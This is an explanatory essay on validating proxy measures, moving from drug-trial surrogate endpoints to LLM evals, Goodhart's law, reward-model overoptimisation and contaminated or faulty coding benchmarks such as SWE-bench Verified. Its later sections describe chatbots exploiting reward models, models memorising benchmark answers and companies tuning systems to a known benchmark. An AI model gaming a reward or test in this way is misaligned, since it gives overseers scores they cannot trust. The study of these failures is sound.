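The number of patients who stopped taking pelacarsen probably wasn't large enough to hide a real benefit, although some people think it was. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) reports that 35.1% of the pelacarsen group stopped early, compared with 18.3% of the placebo group. Stopping would dilute a benefit, but even if all of the 35.1% had stopped on the first day, a 20% reduction in events among everyone else would have left a reduction of about 13% overall. A 15% reduction would have shrunk to about 10%, which is close to the limit of what the trial can exclude. Among people who took their assigned treatment without interruption, 11% of the pelacarsen group and 10.1% of the placebo group had an event. This comparison isn't a fair test, because people who keep taking a drug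 may differ from those who stop, but it doesn't support the idea that stopping was the problem.

Another explanation is that pelacarsen was the wrong kind of drug. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short strand of genetic material that makes liver cells destroy the instructions for a protein in Lp(a). Amgen's olpasiran and Eli Lilly's lepodisiran use a different technique, RNA interference, and may lower Lp(a) further. Nissen thinks these drugs could still work. However, Vidal reports that the results of Lp(a)HORIZON did not depend on how far a patient's Lp(a) fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients needed a slightly larger fall. After seeing the full data, analysts at Leerink Partners cut their estimate of olpasiran's chance of success from 50% to 20%. BioSpace expects the first results for olpasiran in early 2028 and for lepodisiran in March 2029.

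The explanation I would bet on, if the choice were forced, concerns who took part.

Everyone in the trial already had cardiovascular disease, and most were getting good treatment for their LDL cholesterol and blood pressure. Watson noted that observational studies suggest high Lp(a) matters more in people who haven't yet developed the disease, and that lowering LDL aggressively may remove some of the risk from Lp(a). She also said treatment may have begun too late, though she called this speculative.

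This explanation would reconcile the trial with the genetic evidence. People who inherit low Lp(a) have it from birth, before plaque forms in their arteries. Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) for less than five years in people whose arteries were already diseased. Lp(a) could help cause the disease and still make little difference at that stage. The genetic studies could also be misleading, because a variant that raises Lp(a) may affect the body in other ways. One of the four trials under way is in people without established disease, and its results should help show which explanation is right.

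Doctors may want to measure Lp(a) to estimate risk. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) reports that the researchers still urge everyone to have a test. Watson is unconvinced. She points out that homocysteine, another substance in the blood, is also associated with risk, but nobody tells doctors to measure it. Her objection seems fair unless an Lp(a) result changes the treatment, for example by leading a doctor to treat LDL more aggressively.

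### Lowering inflammation

Researchers reported a similar failure at the same meeting. *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) describes a trial of Novo Nordisk's drug ziltivekimab, which neutralises interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that promotes inflammation. The 6,376 participants had cardiovascular disease, chronic kidney disease and raised C-reactive protein (CRP), a common blood marker of inflammation. At 24 months, the median change in IL-6 was 76 percentage points lower with the drug than with placebo, and the change in CRP was 64 points lower. Over a median of 33 months, 17.6% of the drug group and 17.7% of the placebo group had a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The hazard ratio was 0.99 (95% interval 0.88 to 1.11).

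Genetic evidence also supported ziltivekimab, as did a successful trial of a related drug, canakinumab. In that trial, CANTOS, canakinumab reduced cardiovascular events by 15%. It blocks interleukin-1β, which acts earlier in the same inflammatory pathway. If lowering CRP were enough to prevent heart attacks, ziltivekimab should have worked too. CRP may reflect several inflammatory processes, only some of which damage arteries.

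The patients in ZEUS were also about 10 years older than those in CANTOS and had more kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure. Paul Ridker, who presented the results, says ziltivekimab may have failed because it blocks the wrong step or because the trial chose the wrong patients. The first explanation is possible because the genetic evidence is most consistent for variants of the IL-6 receptor, while ziltivekimab binds IL-6 itself. The ongoing ARTEMIS trial, in patients who have had a heart attack, can test the second. BioSpace's *Novo’s troubled cardio drug could find niche in less sick patients* reports that the ARTEMIS patients have less kidney disease and heart failure than those in ZEUS.

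Ziltivekimab also had harmful effects. Serious infections occurred in 20.4% of the drug group and 17.9% of the placebo group, and serious blood clots in the veins occurred in 1.6% and 0.6%. The main outcome did not include either of these harms, so they could have hidden a real benefit, as in the toy case, only by causing some of the heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths, and there is no clear sign that they did.

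### Why LDL cholesterol has held up

LDL cholesterol is the standard example of a marker that has passed this kind of test. The American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025) describes a trial that randomised 12,257 people with atherosclerosis or diabetes, but no previous heart attack or stroke, to evolocumab or placebo. Among the patients whose lipids the researchers tracked, median LDL was 45 mg/dL with the drug and 109 mg/dL with placebo, according to Amgen (2025), which makes evolocumab. Over about 4.6 years, the drug reduced the combined risk of coronary death, heart attack and ischaemic stroke by 25%.

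VESALIUS-CV alone can't show that the fall in LDL caused the fall in events. Evolocumab also lowers Lp(a), and TIMI's *Lipoproteina Levels Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Benefit of Evolocumab* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.32) between the changes in the two markers. A researcher who had measured only Lp(a) would have seen both Lp(a) and events fall, and might have declared Lp(a) a good surrogate.

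The case for LDL as a proxy for cardiovascular events rests on several kinds of drug. Statins reduce the liver's production of cholesterol, ezetimibe blocks its absorption in the gut, and evolocumab helps the liver clear LDL from the blood. Large trials of all three have found fewer cardiovascular events. Any one of these drugs might have some benefit unrelated to LDL, but it is unlikely that all three do. Evolocumab has also reduced cardiovascular events in people both with and without a previous heart attack or stroke.

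Even a drug that lowers LDL cholesterol may not help patients. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by about 72%. But in a trial of 15,067 people, Barter and colleagues (2007) found that the drug increased the risk of cardiovascular events by 25% and the risk of death by 58%. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone, so the most likely explanation is a direct harmful effect that didn't show up in either cholesterol measurement.

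## Predicting effects on the target from past interventions

Statins, ezetimibe and evolocumab all lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, so another drug that lowers LDL will probably prevent some too. To work out how large a fall in LDL to look for and how confident to be, researchers have to go beyond a list of successes and compare how much each past treatment changed the proxy with how much it changed the target.

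Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues published the standard method in 2000. They treat each randomised trial as one data point, with the treatment's effect on the proxy on one axis and its effect on the target on the other. Their original version fitted all the trials in a single statistical model, which Weir and Taylor say was a heavy computation, so a two-stage version became the practical alternative. Callegaro and Tibaldi (2019), in *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials*, describe the steps:

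1. In each trial i, estimate the treatment's effect on the proxy (α_i) and its effect on the target (β_i).
2. Fit a straight line through the pairs, β_i = λ₀ + λα_i + error, giving more weight to trials that measured β_i precisely.
3. Calculate the line's R², the share of the variation in the target effects that the proxy effects account for.

That R² is the trial-level association. If it is 1, the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target perfectly, and if it is 0, the effect on the proxy does not help predict the effect on the target.

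When researchers compare patients, differences in underlying health can make a useless marker look important. Randomisation should make underlying health about the same in a trial's two groups, so health differences don't bias α_i or β_i, the trial's coordinates on the graph. But nobody randomises the differences between trials. If the trials of stronger drugs also enrolled younger patients, the line could partly reflect age.

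Random error makes the points scatter more than the true effects do. The observed variance of the proxy effects is their true variance plus the average squared standard error, and the same is true of the target effects. Researchers can subtract the error variances before calculating R². Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, warn that a common method for this adjustment often fails because the software can't find a solution.

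Rare outcomes make the problem worse. Callegaro and Tibaldi used an artificial dataset of 50 groups with 20 people each, in which R² was 0.77. They then replaced the continuous outcome with a yes/no event that the treatment nearly always prevented. The estimated R² fell to 0.17, because many groups had no events among treated people and the standard method gave implausibly large effects for them. A method that limits extreme estimates recovered much of the association.

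### The surrogate threshold effect

An R² of 0.7 isn't enough for a regulator to decide whether to approve a drug. Sofeu and Rondeau report two objections by Gail and colleagues: no R² below 1 is obviously high enough, and any R² below 1 leaves some uncertainty about a new drug's benefit, no matter how many patients in its trial have the proxy measured.

In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the proxy from which researchers can predict that the effect on the target will be better than zero. Suppose past trials show that each 1-unit fall in a marker prevents 4% of heart attacks on average, and that 95% of trials fall within 10 percentage points of that line. The lower limit of the prediction is then:

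lower limit = 4 × (fall in the marker) − 10

The lower end of the plausible range reaches zero at a fall of 2.5 units, which is the surrogate threshold effect. A drug that lowers the marker by 2 units should prevent about 8% of heart attacks, but the range runs from −2% to 18%, so the drug might do nothing. For a drug that lowers the marker by 3 units, the range is 2% to 22%. With real data, the range also widens for drugs whose effect on the marker is far from the average of past trials. If no available drug can lower the marker by 2.5 units, the marker can't replace heart attacks as the outcome in trials of those drugs, whatever its R².

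### Residual disease in multiple myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow. After treatment, doctors can test the marrow for minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that remain. They usually call a patient negative if the test finds fewer than about 1 cancer cell in 100,000 cells. A good proxy would be valuable because newly diagnosed patients now typically live 7 to 10 years, according to the FDA's draft guidance *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), so survival takes years to measure. The older proxy, response rate, has little room left to improve because more than 90% of these patients respond to new treatments.

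In *EVIDENCE meta-analysis*, Landgren, Prior and colleagues tested whether a treatment's effect on residual disease predicts its effect on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. MedPath reports that they used eight studies with 4,907 newly diagnosed patients. They give two estimates of the trial-level R² at 12 months, 0.67 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.91) and 0.84 (0.64 to more than 0.99), presumably from two ways of fitting the same data.

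This is encouraging, but if the true value is at the lower end of the first interval, more than half of the variation in treatment effects is unexplained. Eight studies are also few data points for fitting a line. Progression-free survival is itself a proxy for how long patients live and how well they feel.

The relationship between effects on the proxy and effects on the target may differ between groups of patients. Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy*, pooled randomised trials with 15,304 patients. The slope between effects on residual disease and effects on progression-free survival was −0.35 for newly diagnosed patients (p < 0.001) but only −0.06 for patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment (p = 0.635). The second result gives little support for assuming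 that the link is as strong in those patients, though it doesn't prove that the link is absent.

The FDA's position on residual disease is suitably limited. Its outside advisers agreed unanimously in April 2024 that companies could use residual disease to seek accelerated approval, which lets them sell a drug while they confirm its benefit. The draft guidance of January 2026 recommends a single randomised trial that uses residual disease to support accelerated approval, then continues until researchers can measure progression and survival. The FDA adds that the analyses its advisers discussed included no trials of CAR-T therapy, which uses modified immune cells, so nobody knows whether the results apply to that treatment. The FDA also considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment and for smouldering myeloma, an early form of the disease. In April, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion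 of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (Craven, 2026) reported that some respondents wanted the FDA to extend the draft to other blood cancers. Each cancer would need a new analysis.

### Why evidence about individuals is not enough

In the analysis by Landgren and colleagues, a negative test for residual disease at 12 months was also associated with longer progression-free survival among individual patients (odds ratio 4.02, 95% interval 2.57 to 5.46). This association is not further support for the trial-level result, because either can be true without the other.

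Schultzberg's proof of this uses product changes like these:

| Change | Effect on the eval score | Outcome gained per point of score, within users | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every row satisfies Prentice's strict condition, yet half the changes that raise the score by a given amount make the outcome worse. Predicting the next change's effect on the outcome requires the rows to follow a common pattern.

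In December 2025, the FDA (2025) accepted the percentage change in total hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate for fractures in late-stage trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* explains that the evidence was at the trial level, meaning that trials with larger differences in density between the drug and placebo groups also had larger reductions in fractures. A regulator can therefore use the average change in density to judge a drug, but a doctor can't conclude from the same evidence that a patient whose density has risen will avoid a fracture.

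### Deciding which product changes to release

Companies that build products on language models often have the records this method requires. When engineers revise a prompt or replace the underlying model, they can run an eval and then an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares their results with everyone else's. Each change tested this way provides one data point, which pairs its effect on the eval with its effect on users.

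Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent. A judge decides whether each reply in the eval correctly resolves the customer's problem. The online outcome is the share of problems resolved without a human taking over or the customer coming back within seven days.

#### Removing the noise

The example uses invented but plausible numbers. The true effects of past changes on the eval have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), and each measurement has an error variance of 1, which gives a reliability of 0.8. The true effects on resolution have a variance of only 0.09, with an error variance of another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. If the true trial-level R² is 0.6, the team will see:

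observed R² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that relied on the 0.24 figure might discard a useful eval. Subtracting the error variances recovers the 0.6 on average, but any one estimate will be rough. Schultzberg ran simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measurements. On average, the uncorrected estimate was 0.37 too low and the corrected one was 0.03 too high, though the corrected estimate's typical error was 0.17.

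The correction needs accurate standard errors. If the team understates them by 20%, the estimated R² is 0.34 instead of 0.6, and the team ships fewer changes than it safely could. Calculating the eval score and the outcome from the same customer sessions is more dangerous, because the two then share random errors. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the estimated R² rises to 0.98.

#### The ship, kill or test rule

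Once the team has estimated the relationship, it can decide which changes to release without an A/B test. Suppose it accepts at most a 10% chance that a change it ships has no effect or a harmful one. In the example, changes improve the eval by 0.5 points and resolution by 0.05 points on average, and the predicted effect of a new change is:

predicted effect on resolution = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured eval gain − 0.5)

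If the effects are normally distributed, the true effect will vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. For the chance of no benefit to be 10%, the prediction has to be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points, which corresponds to an eval gain of 2.94 points. This gain is the surrogate threshold effect, with a 10% risk in place of the usual statistical limit.

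The rule is therefore to ship a change if it gains at least 2.94 points, drop it if it loses at least 3.02, and run an A/B test on anything in between. A change that gains 1 point, for example, still has about a 33% chance of doing nothing for customers or making things worse.

The threshold depends heavily on the trial-level association:

| True R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped untested | Killed untested | Shipped changes with no benefit |
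|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

Even with an R² of 0.6, the team would have to test about 80% of its changes. A more precise eval helps somewhat. Halving its standard error from 1 point to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36, while doubling it to 2 points raises the threshold to 5.18.

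These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship. A team that has to estimate it from its own records will sometimes set the threshold too low. Schultzberg simulated teams that wanted no more than 5% of the changes they shipped to fail to help. With 100 past changes, 20% of teams ended up with a rule that exceeded this limit, and with 400 past changes, 6% did. The rule also limits only how often shipped changes fail to help, not how much damage they do. That may be acceptable for a support agent, but not for a change with a small chance of causing a disaster.

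#### A judge that treats the two versions differently

The calculation so far assumes that the eval's errors are random. A language-model judge can also make systematic errors, and these are harmless to the rule only if they affect the old and new versions equally.

Schultzberg's judge correctly identifies 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. If those rates were the same for both versions, the judge would shrink every effect by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A true gain of 2.0 points would be measured as 1.7, and the trial-level R² wouldn't change.

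A judge that recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies turns that gain into a small loss. With 65% of the new version's replies good, it misses an extra 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points of them:

measured effect = 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = 1.7 − 1.95 = −0.25 points

If the team knew only that the judge's accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, a measured effect of −0.25 would be compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Adding more judges won't help if they share a preference.

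People can address this by labeling replies from both versions and measuring the judge's accuracy on each, but this takes a lot of labeling. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87% requires nearly 1,800 labeled good replies per version. A smaller sample can still usefully limit how large the difference could be, and a team can reserve the labeling for changes that are likely to alter the style of the replies, such as a new underlying model.

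### A real record in which nothing shipped

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on Upworthy's headline experiments, with the clarity ratings as the proxy and clicks as the target. The part of the archive set aside for exploration contains 4,873 experiments. Schultzberg removed those with faulty randomisation or too few readers and kept one headline change from each of the remaining 183. The corrected R² between effects on clarity and effects on clicks was 0.023.

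At a 10% risk, a headline would have needed to gain 134 points on the 100-point clarity scale to ship without a test, so the rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test. A cautious rule should do this when the proxy is weak. A team that had checked only the ratings' reliability might well have trusted them.

Despite the low overall figure, the link could be stronger for some kinds of headline. Schultzberg sorted the changes into ten classes by what they added or removed, and the highest R² in any class was 0.15. But each class had only 9 to 27 changes, too few to confirm a link or rule one out.

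### Mixing different kinds of change

The method assumes that the next intervention will follow the same relationship as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the analysis, and a team can easily violate it by combining all the changes it has ever made.

Suppose prompt edits lower both the eval score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and model replacements raise both by 3 points on average. Within each kind of change, the two effects vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so eval scores can't predict which prompt edit or which model replacement has the better effect on the outcome. Pooling both kinds still gives an R² of 0.81, but only because the eval scores distinguish prompt edits from model replacements, and the team already knew which kind of change it had made.

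This problem especially affects comparisons between whole models. A benchmark may correctly rank a tiny model below a huge one but give no useful information about how two versions of the same model compare.

In a more realistic simulation, the R² was 0.72 for one kind of change, 0.02 for the other, and 0.27 for both together. When the team accepted a 5% risk and applied the rule based on both kinds to the kind with the lower R², 10.6% of the changes it shipped brought no benefit. A rule based on that kind alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to a test.

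Teams should therefore define the kinds of change before looking at the results, and check whether the slope is similar in each. This check won't catch a difference nobody has thought to look for. In another simulation, a fifth of the changes followed a different relationship between proxy and target, and the team didn't know it. The estimated R² was nearly right (0.34, against a true 0.33), but 26% of the shipped changes had no benefit, although the team had accepted a risk of 10%.

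Past decisions can also distort the record. If engineers ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an informal check, the tested changes cover a narrow range of eval scores. This range restriction usually weakens a correlation, but the noise correction can then subtract more variance than the data contain. In Schultzberg's example, the estimated R² is 1 when the true value is 0.6. A team can fix the estimate if it knows what the old check was.

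### Why some decisions need random audits

A team that uses the rule stops collecting the data that would show whether the rule still works. In the support-agent example, the team now runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94 points. It ships changes above 2.94 points based on the eval alone, so it never learns how they affected customers. Schultzberg proves that the remaining test results are compatible with any failure rate among these untested changes, from 0% to 100%.

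In a simulation, the relationship held for six periods, and about 5.6% of shipped changes had no benefit. From the seventh period, true eval gains beyond 2 points began to reduce the benefit to customers, as might happen if engineers had learned to tailor changes to the judge. The team kept shipping about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those shipped now had no benefit or did harm, about three times the 10% the team had accepted. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

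The remedy is to A/B test a sample of the changes that the team would otherwise have shipped untested. When the simulated team tested 40% of these changes, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the problem began. The sample has to be random because engineers who picked the changes themselves might choose the ones they already doubted.

Auditing forty per cent of changes means only about eight audits per period. An audit need not delay the release, because the team can give each change to most customers at once and keep a small group on the old version for comparison. A lower rate would also work but would take longer to reveal a problem, and Schultzberg leaves open which rate is best. If the team worries about throwing away good changes, it can audit a share of the killed ones too.

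### Why most AI safety properties have no such record

A developer could easily calculate how each past change to its models affected a safety benchmark, but for most safety properties, nobody has data on how those changes affected the target.

Honesty and scheming have no agreed outcome to count. Other harms can be counted but are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous help in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a change to its training cuts this by a fifth. An A/B test would need about 3.5 million conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and somebody would have to find the harmful conversations among them. The test would add one point to the graph. For a catastrophe that has never happened, every version has a count of zero, so the graph would be flat whatever the benchmark measured.

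A new model also usually differs from the last in several ways at once, such as size, training data and safety training, and each developer releases only a few major models a year. A relationship between the proxy and the target estimated from small edits to a chatbot's instructions would be weak evidence about a new training method. It would also be unethical for a developer that suspects one version is more dangerous to give it to a random half of its users to find out.

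Validating a proxy can take a lot of evidence, as a successful case from medicine shows. Dennis Black, a researcher on the bone-density project, told UCSF that the team collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients, run by about 15 companies. This let Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) test, in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, whether the relationship held for drugs that work in different ways. The FDA's decision came 12 years after the project began, and according to IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, no other team has qualified a surrogate endpoint for pivotal trials through the same programme. The project took this much data and time even though its target was an outcome that everyone accepts and that hospitals record routinely.

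Some less serious AI failures resemble fractures in that respect. Schultzberg cites work by Gupta and colleagues that compares changes in a judge's scores with business results across versions of a customer-support agent. A developer could do the same for needless refusals. For each adjustment to a safety filter, it would record the effect on an over-refusal benchmark and on how often users have to rephrase a harmless request. After a few hundred adjustments, it might be able to skip some A/B tests. It would still have no evidence about whether a better score on a refusal benchmark makes the next model less likely to help someone build a weapon.

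## What happens when a proxy is optimised or the tested system reacts to it

Suppose a developer finds that, among 40 existing chatbots, those with higher scores on a refusal benchmark give dangerous help less often. It then trains its next chatbot to score as high as possible on that benchmark. None of the 40 chatbots had been trained on the benchmark, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot trained to score high will also give dangerous help less often.

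Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too sweeping, because people often get good results when they choose using imperfect measures. How the link to the target fails determines whether optimising a proxy is harmful or just less useful than it looks.

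### How the link fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure happens because a high score is partly luck, so picking the highest scores also selects for large errors that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but they won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height. Manheim and Garrabrant say this failure is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

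In extremal failure, optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which nobody has checked its relationship to the target. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned from low towers can fail higher up. Similarly, longer chatbot replies may be better within the range of 50 to 300 words, but a model trained to maximise length might write replies of 3,000 words.

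Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the proxy without producing the corresponding change in the target. For example, changing students' grades doesn't teach them anything. Adding stock refusal phrases to a chatbot's replies may not make it any less helpful to an attacker, and some drugs improve a blood marker without helping patients.

Adversarial failure requires another party with its own aims. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If a regulator announced which benchmark it would use, an AI company could behave like the breeders.

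These mechanisms often occur together and can produce the same symptoms, so Ulurmak and Kurban treat the four categories as possible explanations that need evidence of the mechanism itself. If a benchmark score rises but users see no improvement, that alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

### Picking the highest score

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose each system's score is its true target value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected target value of a system with a given score is then:

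expected target = score × (variance of target) / (variance of target + variance of error)

For a system that scores 3, this is 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5, so half of the score is error. The fraction 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 is the score's reliability.

Selecting on this score still helps. The top scorer out of 100 systems has an average score of about 3.5 and an average target value of about 1.8. A random pick would average 0 on the target, and the system that is really best would average 2.5. But the score predicts the target much less well among the top 1% of systems, where their correlation is only about 0.30, compared with 0.71 across all systems. This is due to range restriction, since the top systems' scores vary less.

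With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected target value. This may not hold with heavy-tailed errors, which are usually small but occasionally enormous. An exaggerated example is a grader that scores 999 systems in 1,000 perfectly and gives the other one 10 extra points. Its scores correlate with the target at 0.95, so it would look excellent in a validation study. The top scorer out of 100 systems has an average target value of about 2.3, but the top scorer out of 1,000 averages only about 1.4, because the larger group probably contains a system with the extra points, and that system scores highest regardless of its target value.

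*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases with different distributions of the proxy's errors. If the errors are normal, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers falls towards zero very slowly. If the errors are exponential, which gives them a somewhat heavier tail, and the target has an upper limit, the target stops improving beyond a certain score but doesn't get worse. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the target's, the correlation among the top scorers becomes negative.

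They also offer a rough limit on how selective anyone should be when the errors may be heavy-tailed:

smallest safe fraction to select ≈ √(1/r² − 1)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the target before selection. Under the formula, a developer should select no fewer than about the top half when r is 0.9, and no fewer than the top 14% when r is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This rule of thumb would be far too cautious for normally distributed errors, but a developer can't determine from the correlation alone which kind of error the proxy has. The rare, huge errors that matter most may not appear in a validation sample.

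### Training against a reward model

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for human approval, and training optimises the chatbot heavily for this score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is an early, careful study of how this optimisation affects the target.

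Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a small model's score and tracked the gold score as well. In one version, called best-of-n, the chatbot wrote n replies to each prompt and the researchers kept the one the small model scored highest. In the other, they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself.

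The proxy score went up, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the chatbot is worse than it was before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000, so its fit is not limited to the data used to choose it.

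Random, normally distributed error can't explain the fall, because with only that kind of error the gold score would keep rising with the proxy. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal failure, in which optimisation produces replies unlike any the reward model learned from. This fits their finding that larger reward models had a smaller β, though they did not test the explanation directly.

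Developers usually validate a reward model by checking how well it predicts preferences in a held-out set of replies from before optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal error on this check would be equally robust to optimisation, but they found only weak evidence for this.

Because a model supplied the labels, the experiment leaves out any difference between what people say they prefer and what they want. The gold score is itself a proxy, so results with real people could be worse.

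#### What later studies found

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods can also be overoptimised, and that the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described the results well. Overoptimisation often makes replies too long, but correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The study used GPT-4's judgements as the target, so a preference shared by GPT-4 and the trained chatbots could have hidden some of the damage.

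Another approach is to combine several reward models so that no single model's mistakes decide the score. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. One would expect this if the models share some of their errors, as panels of language-model judges do.

Developers also commonly penalise a chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this could depend on their settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty does not protect against failure when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot can then gain a very high reward from a few greatly overrated replies while its behaviour, as the penalty measures it, hardly changes. With less extreme errors, optimisation can still produce good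 results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K. Once K exceeds about log M, increasing it further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. Ignoring constants, doubling this limit requires squaring M, for example from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million.

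Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M by varying it from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the labels. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Log M accounted for 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain, while √M accounted for only 80.3%. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a particular formula. They have yet to test this relationship with human preferences.

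### Two coding benchmarks

A public benchmark can become a target even if nobody deliberately trains on its score. Developers compare models on it and keep whatever raises the score, and its questions and answers end up in training data. Maintainers often reject patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, which also had a problem with its tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit the company began after progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI selected the 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of these had serious faults.

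The most common fault was a test that required one particular solution, which affected 35.5% of the audited problems. For example, one set of tests would work only if the patch contained a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for things the description did not ask for. The overall fault rate of 59.4% applies only to the 138 hard problems audited, but that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 could be solved only through luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score about 84%.

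OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. For the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. This is convincing evidence that the models had memorised some material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores.

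Unfair tests and contamination make each other worse, even though the first lowers scores and the second raises them. A model that has seen the original fix knows the arbitrary function name the test requires, while an equally skilled model that hasn't seen it will fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes for the software. Once the leading models can solve nearly all the fair problems, the differences between them come increasingly from the unfair ones. A benchmark that was informative when models scored 30% can therefore be of little use for judging models that score 80%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

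OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the tasks. Human engineers judged 249 of those to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark). In a separate review, AI agents and a researcher who made the final decision judged 200 to be broken (27.4%). Neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be underestimates.

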